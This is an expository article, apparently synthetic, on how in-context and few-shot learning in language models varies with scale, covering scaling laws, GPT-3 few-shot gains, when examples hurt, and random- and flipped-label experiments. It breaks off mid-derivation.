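# In-context and few-shot learning in large language models as a function of scale, and the limits of verifying their behaviour

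## Prompts, examples and the size of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Training on a very large body of writing enables it to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model far larger than its predecessors, could often do a task better when the user placed a few worked examples before the question. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model itself unchanged, so the examples have an effect only while they remain in the text.

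How well in-context learning works depends a good deal on the size of the model. Some abilities seem to be entirely missing from small models but present in large ones, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the change is real or comes from how they score the models. A model that does well on tested inputs may also behave differently on untested ones, so it matters what a given number of tests can establish, and whether a proof could establish more.

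### Tokens and probabilities

Language models work with tokens, short strings of characters that are either common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a corpus of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The prompt and response together have to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,450 words at that ratio, which was enough for about 10 to 100 worked examples. Later models have much longer windows.

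Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To produce a response, a program picks one token (the likeliest, or a random draw according to the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again. With random draws, the same prompt can lead to different responses.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens,

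$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003, so a sensible long answer can have a tiny probability.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends partly on how the experimenter scores the options. The model usually doesn't write an answer. Instead, the experimenter computes the probability it assigns to each option and takes the highest. Because this would favour short options, Brown and colleagues compared probabilities per token on most tasks. On three datasets they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are common anyway, because this scored better on held-out development questions.

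### Parameters, data and compute

"Scale" can mean a model's number of parameters, its training data or its training compute. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training data is the number of tokens the model processes during training, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs, for floating-point operations) that training takes.

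A simple approximation ties the three together. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token, so

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out the attention operation, by which the network relates tokens to one another; Brown and colleagues put that at usually under 10% of the total for the models they analysed. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

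Brown and colleagues trained eight models in the GPT-3 family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Within that family, bigger models therefore used more compute but the same amount of data. Across families, models can rank differently by parameters, compute and data, and the standard example is a pair of DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as the existing Gopher model, but with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times the data.

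| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

(Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, which brings the two even closer.) Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, even though it has fewer parameters. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

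Mixture-of-experts models also break the link between parameter count and compute, since they use only some of their parameters for each token and can therefore have more parameters for the same compute. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that no single measure captures all of scale. I therefore need to check which measure "larger" refers to in any experiment.

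### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of its training text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Averaging this over every token gives the pretraining loss. For instance, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 on two tokens give 0.69 and 1.39, which average to a loss of 1.04. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

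Loss falls with scale in a strikingly regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

$$L(N) = (N_c / N)^{0.076},$$

with N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95, a drop of 5%. Similar laws held for data (exponent 0.095) and for well-spent compute (0.050), so ten times the compute buys a loss about 11% lower. The returns are small but steady, and the GPT-3 family continued the compute trend for two more orders of magnitude with only slight deviations. This smoothness is what makes abrupt changes in task scores, if they are real, so surprising.

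A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which cannot happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text, the second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so when a large network has too little data, making it larger barely reduces the loss.

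The two groups disagreed about how to use more compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann's group traced part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments to the weights are as training goes on. The earlier experiments had used one schedule for all runs, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which is good evidence for the later view. It also means that GPT-3, trained on under two tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's twenty, performed worse than a model of its size could have. The parameter count at which an ability first appears in the GPT-3 family therefore depends partly on how OpenAI trained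 those models.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these fitted scaling laws as local empirical models, since their slopes can differ between experimental regimes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that their form and coefficients may also depend on the architecture and the range of model sizes. Loss also depends on the tokenizer and the test text, so losses reported by different laboratories are not directly comparable.

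Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI data on 13 of the company's models, all measured on the same private code, and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025. The plot shows loss against date, and Raschka remarked that he would like to see it against training FLOPs. Without that plot, we cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Compute budgets may have grown less than outsiders suppose. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOPs each, or at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

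### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked example:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The plot fell apart after twenty minutes.
Sentiment:
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single worked example:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

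Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot fell apart after twenty minutes.
Sentiment:
```

A few-shot prompt has several:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of my life, gone.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The songs alone are worth the ticket.
Sentiment: positive

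Review: Even the popcorn was more exciting.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The plot fell apart after twenty minutes.
Sentiment:
```

Few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 experiments typically contained 10 to 100 examples, which Brown and colleagues drew at random from the task's training set. Where a development set existed, they tried a few numbers of examples on it and used the best one for the final test, so their few-shot scores reflect a little tuning that the zero-shot scores do not.

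To score the answer, the experimenter can compare the probabilities of the two labels. If the model gives "negative" 0.45 and "positive" 0.30, the answer counts as negative, even though a quarter of the probability lies on other tokens. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, put this in general form: from a set Y of candidate answers, take

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} f(y_j, C, x),$$

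where x is the new input, C holds the examples and any instruction, and f is the score the model gives a candidate, such as its probability.

Fine-tuning is the older way to specialise a model. The developer continues training the model on a labelled dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, until its weights suit the task. A few-shot prompt does not change the weights, so its examples do not carry over to the next user.

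In-context learning means that a model does a task better because of information in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues count an instruction as such information, while Dong and colleagues define the term by worked examples. The term "few-shot learning" can also cause confusion, because in older machine learning work it usually involves updating the weights. The definition of in-context learning leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

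The few-shot gain is a convenient measure of what the examples contribute. It is a model's few-shot accuracy on a task minus its zero-shot accuracy, and it can be negative. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with them, a gain of 6.9 points.

### Base models, instruction tuning and chance level

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions. Given a bare question, such a model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the base model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Dong and colleagues describe an early case, FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. Both its zero-shot and few-shot performance improved.

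Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. Pretraining loss does not reflect any of this later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, describes loss as a measure of the raw pretrained model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Comparisons by size are therefore easiest to interpret among base models with similar training. A small few-shot gain in an instruction-tuned model does not show that it learns poorly from context, since it may already have understood the instruction without examples.

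Any accuracy figure should also be compared with chance level, the score expected from guessing. Chance level is 50% with two equally common labels, 25% with four options, and close to zero for free-form answers. If 70% of the reviews in a test are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 70%.

Small margins above chance deserve suspicion. In the Word in Context benchmark, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and chance is 50%. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3 with few-shot prompts scored about 55% on the benchmark's 638 development questions but no better than chance on the official test. Brown and colleagues got 51.4% on the development questions in another run with a different random draw of examples.

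### Testing, statistical guarantees and formal verification

Claims about a model's behaviour come in three strengths. One kind comes from testing, which means running the model on chosen or sampled prompts and scoring its outputs. For example, the claim "The model labelled 940 of these 1,000 reviews correctly" covers only those 1,000 reviews.

A statistical guarantee bounds how often a behaviour occurs, at a stated confidence and for a stated distribution of prompts. If someone draws 3,000 reviews at random from a large archive and the model responds abusively to none of them, then with 95% confidence it would respond abusively to fewer than 0.1% of reviews drawn at random from that archive. The bound does not apply to reviews from other sources.

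Formal verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set. For example, one could try to prove that, for every possible review of exactly 20 tokens, the model's most probable next token is either "positive" or "negative". With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such sequences, too many to check by running the model on each.

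## How the benefit of examples grows with model size

Larger language models answer more questions correctly with or without examples. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues made a more specific claim, about the few-shot gain. If A is accuracy, N the number of parameters and k the number of examples, the gain is

$$G_k(N) = A_k(N) - A_0(N),$$

and the claim is that G often rises with N. This doesn't follow from general improvement. A model ten times larger could know far more and still get no more out of its prompt, in which case both scores would rise together and G would stay flat.

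### The GPT-3 experiments

The eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, had the same architecture and context window, and each was tested on the same tasks with no examples (zero-shot), one example, and several examples (few-shot). On average across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size, and few-shot performance rose faster.

Brown and colleagues offered that average as a rough picture only, and individual tasks behave very differently. Subtracting the zero-shot from the few-shot scores for four of the eight models gives these gains, in percentage points:

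| Task | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | +3.7 | +15.0 | +25.3 | +27.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +2.8 | +12.4 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | −20.7 | −6.6 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | −3.5 | +0.8 | +11.5 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Two-digit addition | +1.3 | +3.7 | +40.1 | +23.1 |
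| Three-digit addition | +0.1 | +0.5 | +7.0 | +46.0 |
| Unscrambling words with cycled letters | +4.0 | +14.5 | +25.1 | +34.2 |

The benefit of examples often grows with model size, but not on every task. WebQuestions and the cycled letters fit this pattern well. On HellaSwag, examples made no difference at any size, although the score rose from about 34% to 79% as the models grew. On analogies, they helped only the largest model. On TriviaQA, the gain fell by more than half between the second-largest model and the largest. On LAMBADA, examples considerably lowered the smallest model's score.

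The researchers created new arithmetic tests by generating 2,000 random problems for each of ten operations. They phrased the problems as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" and counted only exactly correct answers. With 50 examples in the prompt, the 175B model got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to 25–26% with four digits and 9–10% with five. The 13B model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other operation less than 10% of the time. Even without examples, the 175B model beat all the smaller models with examples.

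A detail in the full results complicates the story. At 13 billion parameters one example worked better than fifty: 73.0% against 55.5% on two-digit addition, and 15.4% against 8.4% on three-digit addition. Under one-shot prompting, then, the last step up in size takes two-digit addition from 73.0% to 99.6%, which looks a good deal less dramatic than the few-shot figures. (Whether the jump in arithmetic is partly a product of all-or-nothing scoring is a separate dispute.)

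To check whether the model could have memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of them, or 0.8%. For subtraction they found 2 in 2,000. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns or tables, so it doesn't rule out memorisation on its own. But the wrong answers also suggest calculation rather than memorisation, because the model often failed to carry a 1.

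For the second family of tasks, the researchers took the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted them, and asked the models for the originals. In one task they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between each letter and the next, so that "succession" became something like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The 175B model solved 8.3% of these with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with a hundred. With a hundred examples, the 13B model solved 27.3% and the smallest model 0.1%. Gains were smaller on two kinds of anagram.

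No GPT-3 model scored above 0.5% on spelling words backwards in any condition. GPT-3 receives fragments of words rather than letters, which makes all the word tasks harder. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model restored 37.9% of words whose letters had been cycled.

Brown and colleagues took the model's near-zero scores without examples as a sign that it learns these puzzles from the prompt, but it is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether the model is learning a task or recognising it.

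Results were much weaker on ANLI, a test of natural-language inference in which the model decides whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Chance is about 33%, and every model below 175B stayed near that level, even with 50 examples. On the third and last round of questions, the largest model scored 40.2% with examples and 34.5% without. That round has 1,500 questions and the researchers put the standard deviation at 1.2 points, so 40.2% is unlikely to be luck. But the same model scored only 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds, so the ability is weak and shows clearly in only one round of the three.

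### What else can produce a gain

The gain from examples is the score with them minus the score without them, so it can be large because the zero-shot prompt was poor as well as because the model used the examples well. Translation shows this most clearly. On Romanian to English, the 1.3B model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose from 3.2 without examples to 26.3 with one. A single sentence pair is too little to learn Romanian from, so the model had learned the language in training, and the example mostly made clear that the task was translation. The zero-shot scores also rise and fall as models get larger (16.3 at 2.7 billion parameters, 8.3 at 6.7 billion, 20.2 at 13 billion), as one would expect if they depend on whether a model happened to recognise the task.

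LAMBADA has a similar problem. The correct answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a prompt with no examples doesn't indicate this, so the model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank format for the examples but not for the zero-shot test, so the gain reflects both the examples and the change of format. Models of every size did worse with one example in the new format than with none, and they seem to have needed several before the format helped.

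On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, examples raised the 175B model's average from 58.2 to 73.2. But on one of the eight, Word in Context, every model has a zero-shot score of exactly 0, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests a problem with the answer format rather than a lack of word knowledge. Replacing the 0 with 50 raises the 175B model's zero-shot average to about 64.5 and cuts its gain from 15 points to 8.8. The same correction takes 6.25 points off every model's gain, so the gain still grows with size, from 3.4 points in the smallest model to 8.8 in the largest.

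Later work found the same confound in newer models. *ZeroTuning* (2025) tested prompts with one and two examples on four datasets and found improvements on most of them, probably because the examples made the expected output clearer. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the examples lowered accuracy. The paper's method, which adjusts the attention on the first token of the prompt, did better without examples than ordinary prompting did with them. So other methods can provide at least some of the benefit of examples.

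A ceiling distorts the measure in the opposite direction. On two-digit addition the gain fell from 40.1 points at 13B to 23.1 at 175B, but the larger model was already at 76.9% and had only 23.1 points left to win. It won all of them. One can correct for this by dividing the gain by the remaining room,

$$\frac{A_k - A_0}{100 - A_0},$$

which gives 47% for the 13B model and 100% for the 175B model. The same correction doesn't rescue TriviaQA, where examples removed 27% of the 13B model's errors and 19% of the 175B model's. The likeliest reason is that trivia depends on stored facts, and a prompt containing other questions doesn't supply them.

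The set of models is a weakness in the evidence. Each size was trained only once, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, is over 13 times the size of the next largest, with 13 billion. Every other model is less than three times the size of the one before it. Without the largest model, gains would still grow with size on WebQuestions, TriviaQA, LAMBADA and the cycled letters, but there would be almost no gain on the analogies, none on ANLI, and very little on three-digit addition. The most striking results therefore depend on a single model, although several models support the gradual trend.

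### Small models and other families

In-context learning appeared in GPT-3 models far smaller than the roughly 100 billion parameters at which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it originally emerged. On WebQuestions, examples raised the 1.3B model's score from 4.6% to 19.6%, which is higher than the 175B model scored without any.

Small open models show the same trend. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed models of 100 million to 5 billion parameters and compared zero-shot with five-example prompts on eight tasks in commonsense reasoning and problem solving. Examples added 2.1 points on average, and larger models tended to gain more. Google's Gemma 2 gained the most, 4.8 points. One family, LaMini, lost over 2 points, perhaps because it had overfitted its training data.

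A gain of two points is much smaller than GPT-3's gains on arithmetic or word puzzles, but the tasks are different. They include HellaSwag, where Lu and colleagues also found no benefit. They found a clear benefit on the harder ARC science questions, whereas examples barely improved the 175B GPT-3's score on the same benchmark (51.4% to 51.5%). The gain evidently depends on the model and the prompt as well as on the task. The trend with size is also weaker evidence than GPT-3's, because the models come from different developers and differ in their training data. In an extreme case, Alibaba trained the 0.5B version of Qwen2 on 12 trillion tokens and the 1.5B version on 7 trillion.

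Which examples go into the prompt can matter more than the size of the model. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models of up to 30 billion parameters on 24 tasks, with 16 examples each time. They compared random examples with ones chosen because they were similar in meaning to the question. On the classification tasks, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 given similar examples scored higher on average than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX given random ones.

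That result is surprising, but choosing similar examples requires labelled data to search for every new question. A similar example will often already have the right label, so a small model might do well largely by copying it. Still, GPT-3's examples were chosen at random, so its few-shot scores are probably well below what the same models could have reached.

Researchers have also tried to put size and examples into one formula. According to Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, Montgomery and colleagues model task performance as a product, with one factor that rises with training compute and another that rises with the length of the prompt, plus a penalty when the prompt overflows the context window. The form fitted three tasks over a thousandfold range of compute. Written simply, with the penalty left out,

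$$A(C, n) = f(C)\,g(n),$$

where C is training compute and n the prompt length. Lengthening the prompt from n₀ to n then adds f(C) × (g(n) − g(n₀)), which grows with compute because f does. A widening gap would thus be a direct consequence of multiplication. But the same formula makes the ratio between the two scores constant across sizes, and on TriviaQA GPT-3's ratio of few-shot to zero-shot accuracy fell from 1.7 in the smallest model to 1.1 in the largest. Three tasks are not much to build a law on, and this one would fail on that benchmark.

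### When examples hurt

Examples turn some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. The average gain is the first share minus the second, so a small gain can hide many changes in both directions. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, measured both shares for eight Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using examples chosen by similarity. The examples made right answers wrong on up to 14% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and up to 18% in a task of judging a writer's stance. In the 70B base model of the Llama 3 series, they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

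They also estimated how much choosing better examples could help, by trying many candidates and keeping those that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With such examples, the instruction-tuned 8B model came close to the two 70B models on GSM8K. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer, and part of the improvement must come from selecting prompts that happened to work by chance. A more practical method was to include examples only for questions predicted to benefit from them. For six of the eight models, at suitable settings, this matched or beat the accuracy of always including examples and used fewer tokens.

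The case for examples has weakened most in mathematics. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the examples traditionally showed it how. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that for strong recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, adding these examples to a plain instruction to reason step by step did not improve performance. Examples written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, didn't help either. The models largely ignored the examples and followed the instruction.

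Results are less consistent for base models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared five of them on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The scores are pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 sampled answers is right.

| Base model | GSM8K, zero-shot → few-shot | MedCalc, zero-shot → few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 83.3 | 42.7 → 52.1 |
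| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 → 93.3 | 61.9 → 44.8 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 → 93.0 | 52.1 → 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 96.2 | 70.1 → 79.1 |

The paper interprets this as showing that base models improve with examples, but scores fall in five of the ten comparisons. The direction of the change varies by model family. The three Qwen3 models lose on GSM8K and gain on MedCalc, while the other two do the reverse. The Qwen3 models' gains on MedCalc also don't rise steadily with size (9, 20 and 9 points).

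Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought without prompting, mostly do worse with worked examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Adding long worked solutions to the prompt lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, and accuracy fell further as the number of examples rose. Two of the five were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which has the same style as the examples, so unfamiliar style can't explain their lower accuracy.

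*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) seems to contradict this. On the 2024 AIME, a single example gave the best accuracy for most of the R1-derived models it tested, and raised the 32B model's accuracy by 467% over a bare "direct" prompt. But for such a rise to be possible, the accuracy must have started below 18%, which suggests the direct prompt suited the model poorly, much as with GPT-3's zero-shot translation. Adding further examples rarely helped and often hurt, which agrees with the other study.

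Examples can also hurt performance outside mathematics. *Absurd World* (2026) gave models puzzles set in worlds with altered rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every puzzle without examples but between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed nearly perfect.

One plausible mechanism is the length of the examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores. It tests models on harder problems without examples, because a model tends to reason at about the length it has just seen, which can be too short. This worked well for some base models, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without examples, so there is no general rule even among models of 2026.

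On balance, examples are still useful with base models and wherever the form of the answer is hard to describe. For a reasoning model on a hard problem, it is usually better to leave them out. Most of these experiments used models that are smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, and whether examples help those systems is largely an open question.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

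Accuracy generally rises and then falls as more examples are added, even though context windows can now hold a thousand or more. *AdapShot* (2026) varied the number of examples from 0 to 1,024. Qwen2.5-7B did best with 256 to 512 on most tasks. On QNLI, a question-answering inference test, its accuracy peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then slowly declined. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% to 73% on a science benchmark when the number doubled from 256 to 512. On a grammar test, it stayed between 50% and 60% regardless of the number of examples.

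*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found the same rise and fall, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples even in larger models, though the 14B model outperformed the 7B one throughout. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning continued to improve with more data while prompting got worse.

Tasks with many possible labels are an exception. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) used five such classification tasks. Dropping examples to shorten the prompt worked well at first, but accuracy fell steeply as the prompt approached an eighth of its original length. This makes sense, since a prompt with fewer examples than labels can't show the model every label.

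Long context windows have uses besides holding examples. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent on 42 tasks for 12 hours, once with a window of 200,000 tokens and once with a million. The agent scored higher with the longer window throughout, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end. The agent's record of its own work filled the window, so the result provides little evidence about worked examples.

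Training a model on long context windows may lower its zero-shot accuracy, which affects how to interpret the few-shot gain. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. At every model size, zero-shot accuracy on language-understanding and knowledge tests peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. They attribute the decline to models storing less information in their weights when the surrounding text already supplies it.

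In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, with more or fewer relevant documents alongside each question. More relevant documents in training raised accuracy when helpful documents were present at test time and lowered it when they were absent, and both changes widened the gap between the two scores. A few-shot gain can also grow partly because the model has become worse at answering without examples, so the zero-shot score needs reporting next to it.

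## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Worked examples can help a model in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify which familiar task the user wants, even if their labels are wrong, and applies what it knows from training. For example, a single sentence pair got GPT-3 to translate from Romanian. In task learning, the model picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that training did not supply.

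Ordinary few-shot accuracy cannot separate the two. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by the new review "The plot fell apart after twenty minutes." A model that already knows how to judge reviews only has to notice what the labels are, and it will answer "negative". A model that works out the rule from the four examples will also answer "negative". To tell them apart, experimenters keep the reviews and change the labels:

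| Review in the prompt | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would happily watch it again tomorrow. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Two hours of my life, gone. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| The songs alone are worth the ticket. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| Even the popcorn was more exciting. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
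| **New review, by recognition alone** | negative | negative | negative | a guess |
| **New review, by learning alone** | negative | a guess | positive | bar |

Real models do some of each, so their scores fall between the last two rows.

### Random labels

The first test was to replace the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that this barely lowered performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, which surprised people. Performance depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. When a model had no other way of knowing the possible labels, examples labelled with random English words still worked better than examples with no labels. The models seem to have been recognising tasks they already knew and learning very little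 from the examples.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reran the test and disagreed. They used open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, and tried every number of examples that fitted in the context window. They also recorded the probability each model gave to the correct label, which can fall a long way before the answer changes. Where correct labels had let a model do better than chance, random labels almost always made it worse. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random labels lowered the 70B LLaMA-2 model's average log-likelihood by 0.51, which means the geometric mean of its probability on the correct label fell by about 40%. Much of this effect did not show up in accuracy. Among the Falcon models, only the 40B one lost a sizeable amount of accuracy on that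 task.

Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why the earlier study missed the effect. It always used 16 examples, and the drop in performance grows with more. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models show a stronger effect. On some tasks, its models may also have already been close to guessing, so their performance had little room to fall.

Another, simpler reason is that random labels are right half the time in a task with two equally common labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, varied the share of correct labels for seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. With 32 examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged a macro-F1 of 49.3 across 16 datasets when all the labels were correct, 45.1 when half were and 29.0 when none were. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights every label equally.) Without examples,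 it scored 33.8. Making half the labels wrong lowered the score by only about four points, roughly as Min's group would have predicted, while making them all wrong lowered it below the score without examples. A small drop under random labels is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores labels.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harsher test, because the examples contradict what the model knows. The main study is *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2023). They tested 18 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM (PaLM with instruction tuning). The seven tasks were sentiment, financial sentiment, hate speech, subjective versus objective sentences, question type, duplicate questions and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Each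 prompt held 16 examples per class, or 32 for a two-label task, and each dataset supplied 100 test items. The researchers left question type out of the flipping test because it has six labels.

The experimenters flipped the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples therefore gets most answers "wrong", so accuracy below 50% indicates that it has adopted the reversed rule. A model that scores 80% with correct examples should score 20% with flipped ones if it adopts the rule perfectly.

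With every label flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy barely changed and often stayed above 50%. Every GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance. The average over six datasets of 100 items has a sampling error of about two points, so 22.5% is too far below chance to be explained by sampling error. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override prior knowledge.

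The 50% line deserves less weight than they gave it. Suppose a model has accuracy a with correct examples. When the labels are flipped, suppose it follows the examples on a share q of the questions and its earlier knowledge on the rest, with the same accuracy a at applying either rule. Its score F is then

$$F = (1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a - F}{2a - 1}.$$

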